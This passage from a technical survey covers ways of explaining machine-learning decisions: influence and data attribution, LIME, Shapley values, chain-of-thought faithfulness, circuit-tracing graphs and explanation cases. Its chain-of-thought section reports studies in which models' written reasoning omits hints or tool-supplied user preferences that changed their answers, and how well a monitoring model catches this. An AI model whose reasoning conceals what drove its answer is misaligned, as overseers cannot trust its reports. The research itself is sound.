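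In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) retrain the network on different subsets of the training cases, then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which cases were included. The linear model's coefficients are the influence scores. Its predictions are accurate, but according to Park and colleagues, a good fit may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of networks.

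TRAK is a substitute for datamodels that needs much less computation. It approximates the network near its trained parameters by a linear classifier whose inputs are gradients, and shortens these gradients by random projection, which roughly preserves their similarities. It then applies a formula for the effect of removing a case from a linear classifier, averages the results over several networks, and sets small scores to zero. On average, TRAK matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. For finding sets of training images whose removal changes an output, TRAK with 100 networks did about as well as datamodels with 50,000 networks.

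Still, the scores were far from perfect. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's linear datamodeling score was 0.355 with 100 networks. Its rankings of individual cases had a correlation of 0.26 with those of the datamodels, compared with 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential cases from unimportant ones. Shortening the gradients too much can eliminate that separation.

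### Evidence for a fact and the cause of an answer

Park and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates similarity from influence in a language model. They trained the model on short texts and chose questions that it could answer only after this training. Annotators had already marked which texts state which fact. The researchers removed texts in three different ways, retrained the model each time, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the questions:

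| How the researchers chose the texts to remove | Agreement with the annotations (1 is perfect) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard word-matching formula | 0.77 | 10% |
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| The annotations themselves | | 12% |

Removing every text annotated as stating a fact did little damage, and removing the texts TRAK selected did almost three times as much. The annotations may contain errors, but Park and colleagues doubt that errors explain the whole difference. They suggest that the model can also combine facts from several texts, such as "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", or learn a pattern of language. For example, it may learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian".

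A user who wants to know whether an answer is true should therefore see the texts that state the fact, which are a justification in the sense used earlier. A developer who wants to know why the model gives that answer needs the influential texts, which may not mention the fact.

The same gap appeared with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Removing the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked as most influential, less than 0.5 percent of the data, lowered the similarity between an image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's internal representation lowered it by 0.11.

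### Exact influence and its cost

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows that the weak results for deep networks are largely due to poor estimates of influence, not to influence itself being a poor guide to what happens when cases are removed. Its method works backwards through the entire training run to calculate exactly how the weight of each case affected the final output, rather than approximating the influence function.

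MAGIC fixes all the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the cases. Two networks with the same training data but different random choices can classify the same input differently, and no score for training cases can explain that difference. Earlier methods predict how networks would behave on average after retraining, while MAGIC predicts how one particular network would have behaved, which is closer to what a user wants to know about a decision.

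When the researchers removed a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, they removed examples only from the data for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. MAGIC's score was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed 20 percent of the data, because it adds up the effects of single cases, and for large groups that sum no longer matches the group's actual effect.

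The main obstacle to using MAGIC is the amount of computation it needs. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. On CIFAR-10, an explanation took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Earlier methods were 20 to 100 times slower for a single output, but their total computation stays roughly constant as the number of outputs grows, while MAGIC has to repeat its computation for each one. Explaining 1,000 decisions would take as much computation as training the network 3,000 to 5,000 times. Developers may also have to modify the training procedure so that small changes in the data have predictable effects.

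*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that reduce this computation by handling many outputs in each backward pass. Each pass measures influences on a weighted combination of outputs, and the algorithms choose combinations from which a program can estimate the influences on each output. MAGE is designed to estimate influence values accurately, and SPELL to predict the results of retraining accurately. On CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, each did its own task better than the existing alternatives for the same number of passes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the backward calculation, applied it to models with up to two billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models have.

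### Which measure finds sensible examples

A user who sees a training example next to an output may care less about retraining than about whether the example makes sense. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures with this use in mind. They used six data sets of images, texts and tables, and three tests that they regard as minimum requirements:

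- The ranking of training cases should change if one replaces the trained model with an untrained one. Otherwise the measure ignores the model.
- The top case should belong to the class that the model output.
- If a class contains hidden subclasses, the top case should belong to the right one. A cat that the model labels "animal" should come with another cat, not a frog.

These are the results for eight of the measures. The percentages are averages over the experiments:

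| Measure | Depends on the model | Right class | Right subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | no | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine in the last hidden layer | yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | not reliably | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence functions | yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence functions | yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
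| Dot product of gradients | yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of gradients | yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The cosine between gradients did best on both class tests. It compares only the directions of two gradients, while a dot product also depends on their lengths. Suppose the input's gradient is (1, 0) and two training cases have gradients of (0.9, 0.1) and (5, 20). The first points in almost the same direction as the input's gradient (cosine 0.99), and the second points in a very different direction (cosine 0.24). But the dot products are 0.9 and 5, so the dot product ranks the second case higher because its gradient is much longer.

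Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions went wrong because a few training cases with extremely long gradients ranked highest for many different inputs, whatever the inputs' class. Pruthi and colleagues had the same problem with TracIn, and left misclassified training cases out of some of their lists because these cases scored strongly for many inputs. Such cases resemble the hubs among nearest neighbours, although they may actually affect many outputs.

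The gradient cosine succeeds partly because it uses the labels, which gives it an advantage in a test of whether the labels match. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a simple linear classifier, it is the product of two cosines, one for the inputs and one for the errors. The cosine for the errors can't be negative when the two classes are the same.

The class tests also measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether a case had any influence. A dog image that helped a network recognise a fish would fail them because its class is different. Gradient cosine is therefore a reasonable choice for showing users similar cases that the model treats alike, but a high score in these tests doesn't show what would happen if those cases were missing from the training data.

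### Are neural networks memory-based after all?

A finished network does not look up its training cases. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that it nevertheless uses them in a way that resembles a weighted vote. A kernel machine is a model that stores training cases and computes its output from their similarities to the input:

y = Σ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ) + b

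K is the kernel, which measures similarity, and aᵢ is the weight of training case i. (Some kernel machines also pass the result through a further function.)

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each training case contributes to every step, and the resulting change in the output for x depends on how well the output's gradient at x lines up with its gradient at that case. If the steps are infinitely small, these contributions add up over training so that the final output equals the output before training, b, plus one term for each training case. In each term, K(x, xᵢ) is the total alignment of the two gradients over training, and aᵢ reflects how sensitive the loss on case i was to the output for that case. TracIn adds up very similar quantities at a few checkpoints.

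Domingos concludes that this makes deep networks much easier to interpret, because it identifies the right space in which to compare an input with the training cases. The theorem supports the idea that similarity in terms of gradients is connected to the output, which distance between raw inputs need not be. But the theorem's conditions limit what a user can do with it.

Real training takes steps of finite size. Domingos considers the approximation generally good because the steps have to be fairly small anyway, but he leaves open how far it holds beyond that. The proof covers plain gradient descent, including the version that uses batches, and he leaves extending it to other variants as an open problem.

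The weights aᵢ also depend on the input, which is a more serious difference. In an ordinary kernel machine, each stored case has a fixed weight, so a program can compute the output for a new input from the stored cases alone. Here the program would also need the gradients for the new input at every point in training. The finished network uses none of these gradients to compute its output, so the sum describes the output but doesn't show how the network computed it.

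The sum also has a term for every training case, and the theorem does not ensure that a few of them dominate. Removing a case with a large term would not necessarily change the output by that amount, because training would then take a different course and all the other terms would change too.

### Influence in large language models

A language model's training cases are stretches of text, and there may be billions of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, mainly by using EK-FAC, an approximation that makes the inverse Hessian practical to work with.

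They found that the influence patterns were sparse and became more abstract in larger models. Surprisingly, they also found that influence fell almost to zero when the order of the key phrases was reversed. For example, a training text that names a country and then its capital could influence a sentence that names them in the same order, but would have hardly any effect on one that names the capital first. A search for shared words would rank the text equally high in both cases.

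No one can check such estimates by repeatedly retraining a 52-billion-parameter model. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers also evaluate influence scores by how useful they are for other tasks, such as selecting good training data. EK-FAC was one of the earlier methods that did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. That test used random groups of cases, so the texts at the very top of an EK-FAC ranking may still be influential, but the result is a reason to be careful with the rest.

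*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that starts with a text the model generated and makes two altered copies of the model, one that fits this text better and one that fits it worse. The method then ranks the training texts by how much their loss differs between the copies. This avoids retraining the model without each training text, but it assumes that the texts whose loss differs most are the ones from which the model learned to produce the output.

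### Verbatim matches in the training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present OLMoTrace as a way to trace a language model's output back to trillions of training tokens (words or pieces of words). It looks for the longest passages of the output that also occur word for word in the training text, using a sorted index to make the search fast. It then retrieves documents that contain these passages and ranks them with BM25, but it does not estimate their influence on the output.

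A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which is useful for checking a quotation or finding a source. It doesn't show that the document caused the output. If a sentence occurs in a thousand documents, removing one of them would probably change nothing, as with the 43 nouns. The model might also have learned to produce the same words from paraphrases. In Park and colleagues' experiment, BM25 was best at finding texts that stated a fact and worst at finding texts whose removal mattered.

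Exact matching also misses slightly altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens, but its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points lower on snippets of more than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared.

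*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions. It found that 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's written reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation, and only about 1 percent in the decision itself. This may be partly because a decision is only a few words long. A user would still mostly see sources for the wording around the decision, so the matches can reveal little about the decision itself.

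### Recent tests on language models

*Under the Influence* (2026) is the first systematic test of influence functions on a language model's pretraining data. The texts the methods picked out were relevant on average, but some did not contain the property under study. A text can score high because it shares with the output another feature that often occurs alongside that property. How often this happened depended on the property, the size of the model and the approximation used. A user shown three influential texts may therefore recognise a common theme that had nothing to do with their influence.

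Long documents cause another problem because most gradient methods score a document by its average over all tokens. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token document are relevant and score 5 each, while the rest score 0. The average is only 0.05, so a short, vaguely related text could easily rank higher. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that repeated and distracting material in the training text makes attribution worse, and improved the results by scoring each document only on its highest-scoring tokens.

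*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared existing tracing methods on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased texts, and finding the texts behind a factual answer. No method was best on all three, simpler methods were sometimes a reasonable alternative, and the results depended on each task's setup. For a single important decision by a small or fine-tuned model, a developer can check a method's ranking instead of relying on it, by retraining the model without the listed cases and comparing the result with that of retraining without the same number of random cases.

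## Comparison with feature scores, written reasoning and circuit tracing

Developers can also explain a decision by scoring the input's features, by having a language model write out its reasoning, or by tracing which internal parts of a network led to the output. These methods can be compared with decision-tree paths and nearest training examples on four points: whether the explanation records the computation or reconstructs it, what it consists of, how someone can check it, and what resources it requires.

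A decision tree's path is a record of the tests that led to the decision. Anyone who has the tree can repeat those tests, and the program produces the path with almost no computation. Feature scores, written reasoning and circuit tracing each do worse on at least one of these points, but they work on models that have no readable path.

### LIME

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, which calculates such scores for any classifier by imitating it near a single input. For a text, it works as follows:

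1. List the words in the text.
2. Make thousands of variants by deleting random words.
3. Run the classifier on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words present, using only a limited number of words. Its coefficients are the scores.

The linear model g is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

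Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where πₓ(z) = e^(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the variants z, f(z) is the classifier's probability for the class, D is the distance from the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as D grows. Nugent and Cunningham fitted a similar model around an input in 2005, but they used its coefficients to find neighbours, whereas LIME shows the coefficients.

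LIME is therefore a surrogate that only has to imitate the model near one input. It reconstructs the decision from features, and a developer can check the reconstruction by measuring how well the linear model fits the original model's outputs on the variants. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a decision made by a model with 1,000 decision trees, and about 10 minutes to explain one made by an image network.

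In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 percent of held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The scores helped users see that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, which was a good reason not to trust it.

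A linear model can fail if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of parts also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues note that deleting patches of a photo can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photos "retro", because the tone is not in any one patch. They consider LIME fairly robust to the random sampling of its variants, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this sampling makes the scores uncertain and that users should not overlook the uncertainty.

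The width σ can change LIME's scores even without random sampling. Take the OR function with three features, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, and the input (0, 0, 1). Suppose LIME uses all eight inputs as variants, and each coefficient measures the effect of keeping a feature's value instead of flipping it. If σ is very small, only the variants with a single flip matter, and the scores are 0, 0 and 1. If σ is very large, all eight variants count equally, and the scores are −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. A user would conclude from the first set of scores that only the third feature matters, and from the second that all three matter equally.

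### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to replace such choices with a principle from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

Let v(S) be the model's average output over inputs that share the values of x on the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is:

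φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain feature i, and M is the number of features. The formula gives the same result as revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the average output changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

For the OR function, suppose every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Before anything is revealed, the average output is 7/8. These are the changes for the input (0, 0, 1):

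| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1/8 | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −1/8 | 0 | +1/4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −1/4 | −1/8 | +1/2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | −1/8 | +1/4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | +1/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/8 |
| Average | −1/12 | −1/12 | +7/24 |

The three values add up to 1/8, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 7/8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy it together with missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more). LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these properties. With a very large σ, for instance, the linear model gives 3/4 for (0, 0, 1), where the OR function gives 1.

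Shapley values depend on the population as well as on the model and the input. If each feature were 1 only one time in a hundred, the third feature's value would rise from 0.29 to 0.98 for the same function and input. The values are therefore a reconstruction relative to a chosen background population. Checking that they add up confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the background is appropriate.

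An exact calculation needs the average output for every set of features, which is 8 sets for the OR function, 4,096 for the twelve features of a Dutch noun, and more than a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values from a sample of sets, and suggest drawing the missing features independently to simplify the averages. For Dutch nouns, independent draws would again create impossible inputs.

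### One decision under each method

The OR example shows how much these explanations can differ even when all of them are correct. For the nearest neighbours, suppose the memory holds the seven other inputs and every feature counts equally:

| Method | Explanation for (0, 0, 1) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Path, testing the features in order | Feature 1 is 0, feature 2 is 0, feature 3 is 1 | What did the tree test? |
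| Sufficient reason | Feature 3 is 1 | What guarantees the class? |
| Counterfactual | (0, 0, 0) | What is the smallest change that alters the class? |
| Nearest neighbours | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with class 1, (0, 0, 0) with class 0 | Which stored cases voted? |
| Influence on the class | None for any single case | Would the class change without this case? |
| LIME with a very small σ | 0, 0, 1 | Which features matter close to this input? |
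| Shapley values | −1/12, −1/12, 7/24 | How did each feature move the output away from the average? |

(If one of the two neighbours with class 1 were missing, the vote would be tied, and the next ring holds only cases with class 1.)

The first two features get negative Shapley values because a 0 makes class 1 less likely while the third feature is unknown. Once the third feature is known to be 1, the first two have no effect. A loan applicant who read a negative score as advice to change that feature would therefore be mistaken. The sufficient reason avoids this mistake because it includes only the third feature.

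A language model might explain the same answer by writing "the third value is 1, so the result is 1". This reasoning is correct and matches the sufficient reason. But a model that always guessed 1, and so was right on seven of the eight inputs, could have written the same sentence.

### Written reasoning as a trace in words

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is partly a record of the computation, because the model uses the words it has already written to produce the next ones. But the model computes each word in its layers, and the text can leave out factors that affect that computation. The method takes little extra compute, because it needs no second model and only adds the words of the reasoning.

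One way to check written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning more in some tasks than in others. Another way is to change the input in a way that alters the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions the change. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues systematically affected the answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

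*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and a third, in which Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. This kind of training still seems to help, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

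Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 69.7 percent of these cases overall, from 39.7 percent for the lowest-scoring model to 89.9 percent for the highest. The type of hint made a large difference:

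| Source of the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer in a supposed earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced too few cases and is not in the table.

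The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment, so they are not fixed properties of a model. With Young's second method, which started with a keyword search, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3 percent instead of 53.9. A model can mention the professor without acknowledging that the opinion decided its answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because the hints were more explicit.

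Users may not see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 answers that followed a hint. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the visible answer. It left the hint out of both in only 11.8 percent.

### Cues from tools, and cases without hints

Models now often work as agents that read emails and files through software tools, so a cue can come from a tool's output as well as from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained a cue about the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails.

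The researchers then measured how often the answer followed the user's preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the clue and the reasoning records that decision in 60 percent of those, unrecorded adoption is 20 percent of all answers. On all 15 models, unrecorded adoption was higher when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete for clues in the user's message.

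Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers tailored to the user. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.019 when the clue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool. Seeing the reasoning helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, a little in all conditions. The researchers note that they measured whether the text reports a decision, not whether the text caused the answer.

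Reasoning can also be misleading without any planted cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, sometimes citing the hemispheres the two places are in. It also answered "no" to the second question 126 times out of 200, in one case on the grounds that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Either argument might convince a user who saw only one of the questions.

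The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the accuracy on the two questions differed by at least half and the errors fitted a general bias towards "yes" or "no". The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They acknowledge that changing the wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts. They stress that consistent answers are necessary for faithful reasoning but do not prove it.

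*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar idea to hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It looks for factors that significantly change a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its reasoning. This test can expose an omission, but only for factors that a person or program has chosen to test.

Training can make a model's written reasoning more complete. In examples from *CRoS* (2026), a model trained with a new method worked out the correct answer, noted that the question's metadata suggested a different one, and gave that wrong answer. Its reasoning was a better record of how it reached its answer than that of a model that did not mention the metadata, but it did not justify the answer.

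### Attribution graphs

Researchers can try to recover a model's steps from its internal numbers instead of relying on the model's own account. An exact path exists for some networks, but it is far too long to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an approximate but more readable method developed at the AI company Anthropic. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal parts that contributed to one output and the connections between them.

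The layers of a language model contain attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately. The method works in six steps:

1. Train a replacement for the MLPs, made of many units of which only a few are active at a time. (The researchers call these units "features", but they are internal parts, not properties of the input.)
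2. Run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention at the values it computed.
3. Wherever the units fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add the difference as an error term.
4. Calculate each connection from a unit s to a later unit t as aₛ · w(s → t), the activity of s times the weight between the two. The incoming connections of a unit add up to its total input.
5. Remove the units and connections with little effect on the output, then group and label the rest by hand.
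6. Test the result by changing the activity of some units in the original model.

A tiny network that computes the OR function illustrates step 4. It has two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), and outputs h₁ − h₂. For the input (0, 0, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the graph is a single chain from x₃ to h₁ to the output. It leaves out h₂, although an active h₂ would have lowered the output. Ameisen and colleagues report the same limitation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a standard graph does not show the "can't answer" units that have to be switched off before the model answers a question.

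The error terms guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't extend to other prompts, because the error terms are specific to this one. Without error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50 percent of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones.

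The interventions provide better evidence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, the graph had one route for the last digit, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5, and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the activity of the units for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. Reversing the units for the 9 gave 91, which is harder to interpret.

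### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable units. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. The completeness score is the share of each unit's input that does not come directly from error terms, averaged over all units and weighted by their importance.

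Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from unit A and 20 percent from an error term, and A gets 75 percent from the words and 25 percent from another error term. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, while the completeness score lies between 0.75 and 0.80. The replacement score is lower because it accumulates the errors along the chain.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures, using a method that lets the model share a fixed number of active units among its layers. On 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about eight billion parameters, the method had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.589 and 0.897 for the earlier training method. A replacement score of 0.617 means that about 38 percent of the influence on the output in these graphs still starts from error terms that no one can interpret.

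In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of units cut the unexplained variation in the MLPs' outputs by only about 11 percent. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variation would take about 76 times as many units. Even at their fastest speed, one training run of 3.2 billion tokens takes about a day and a half on 128 processors. Each graph then needs further computation, and a person may have to interpret hundreds of units.

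Neither score measures whether the original model uses the same steps as the replacement. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off units one at a time. One unit's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect in the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the results were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

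Fixing the attention also limits what the graphs can explain. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to a unit that responds to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". In another example, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. They could not trace why, because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term.

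Anthropic has open-sourced tracing tools, and other researchers have extended the method. *ADAG* (2026) traces the output through the model's own neurons and uses a program to group and describe them, so people don't have to label them by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also takes images, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to image generators, but each graph explains one internal unit at one position and one step rather than a whole image. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to check a model's written reasoning against its internal computation, though this check can't be more reliable than the graphs it uses.

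### The methods side by side

| Explanation | Record or reconstruction | Consists of | How to check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree path | Record | Tests | Repeat the tests | Almost none |
| Nearest neighbours that voted | Record | Training cases | Recalculate the distances and votes | A search of the stored cases |
| Sufficient reason | Neither: a property of the model's outputs | Feature values | Search for an exception | Low for a tree, often high for other models |
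| Influence on a network's output | Usually an estimate | Training cases | Retrain without the cases | From one gradient per case to several training runs |
| Path in a surrogate tree | Reconstruction | Tests | Change a tested feature and rerun the original | Training a second model |
| LIME | Reconstruction | Feature scores | Measure the fit near the input | Thousands of runs of the model |
| Shapley values | Reconstruction | Feature scores | Compare with an exact calculation, if feasible | Doubles with each feature unless estimated |
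| Written reasoning | Partial record | Words | Change the input or the text and rerun | The extra words |
| Attribution graph | Reconstruction with error terms | Internal units | Change the units in the original model | Training the replacement, then analysing each graph |

| Explanation | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree path | Which tests produced the output | That every test was necessary, or that the output is correct |
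| Nearest neighbours that voted | Which cases produced the output | Which shared features mattered |
| Sufficient reason | That certain values guarantee the class | Which steps the model carried out |
| Influence on a network's output | What would probably change without certain training cases | That those cases resemble the input or support the answer |
| Path in a surrogate tree | How a similar model reaches the same output | How the original reached it |
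| LIME | Which features matter near the input, if the fit is good | That a different width would give the same scores |
| Shapley values | How the features share the difference from an average output | Which features are sufficient, or what to change |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before answering | That nothing else affected the answer |
| Attribution graph | Particular internal steps, once interventions confirm them | The whole computation, including why attention went where it did |

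## What people gain from paths and examples

A developer who can report the exact path or the training examples that determined a decision still has to find out whether this helps the people who receive it. Some researchers ask people to rate explanations. Others test whether people can predict a program's outputs, or whether they make better decisions with its advice. Researchers have also tried showing examples other than the nearest ones, because the example that most influenced the program's output may not be the one a person finds most convincing.

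### Cases closer to the decision boundary

Suppose a program predicts whether people are over the legal limit for driving based on what they drank, and it predicts that a man who had 10 units of alcohol is over. The most similar stored case is a man who had 11 units and was also over the limit. The first man could object that the other man drank more. The case of a man of the same weight who had only 7 units and was still over the limit would be a stronger argument.

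Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, describe such a case as lying between the input and the decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that receive one class and inputs that receive another. An earlier method by Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues, called explanation-oriented retrieval, finds these cases by scoring every stored case X that has the same class as the output:

utility(X) = Σ wₐ · eₐ(X) / Σ wₐ

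The sums run over the features, wₐ is the weight of feature a, and eₐ(X) measures how well X's value on that feature supports the output. An expert has to draw a curve for eₐ for each feature and class, so five features and two classes require ten curves. For the output "over the limit", the curve for units of alcohol is low if the stored person drank more than the new one. It is high if the stored person drank less, but falls gently as the difference grows.

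Cummins and Bridge avoid this work by using only the similarity measure that the classifier already has. The simplest version of their method has two steps:

1. Find the case most similar to the input that has a different class and lies beyond the boundary.
2. Show the case of the output class that is most similar to the case from step 1.

If three stored people had 11, 8 and 7 units, all over the limit, and a fourth had 5, which is under it, the first step finds the person with 5 units and the second step finds the person with 7. A stricter version also requires the second case to be more similar to the input than the first case is. Another version favours cases that lie between the input and the first case on as many features as possible.

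To compare the methods, Cummins and Bridge used data on 127 people whom researchers had breathalysed in Dublin pubs. They showed 30 staff and students of their department pairs of explanation cases for correct predictions, and asked which case was more convincing. Each method took part in 90 of the 180 comparisons:

| Method | Times preferred, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Simplest version | 61 |
| As many features as possible in between | 57 |
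| More similar to the input overall | 36 |
| Expert's curves | 14 |

Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that the curves they used may have been wrong for this task. A bigger limitation is that they left the nearest neighbour out of the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that people prefer cases near the boundary to the nearest case. As evidence for that preference, they cite a test in which one expert preferred the case nearer the boundary for eight of nine inputs. For the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the input.

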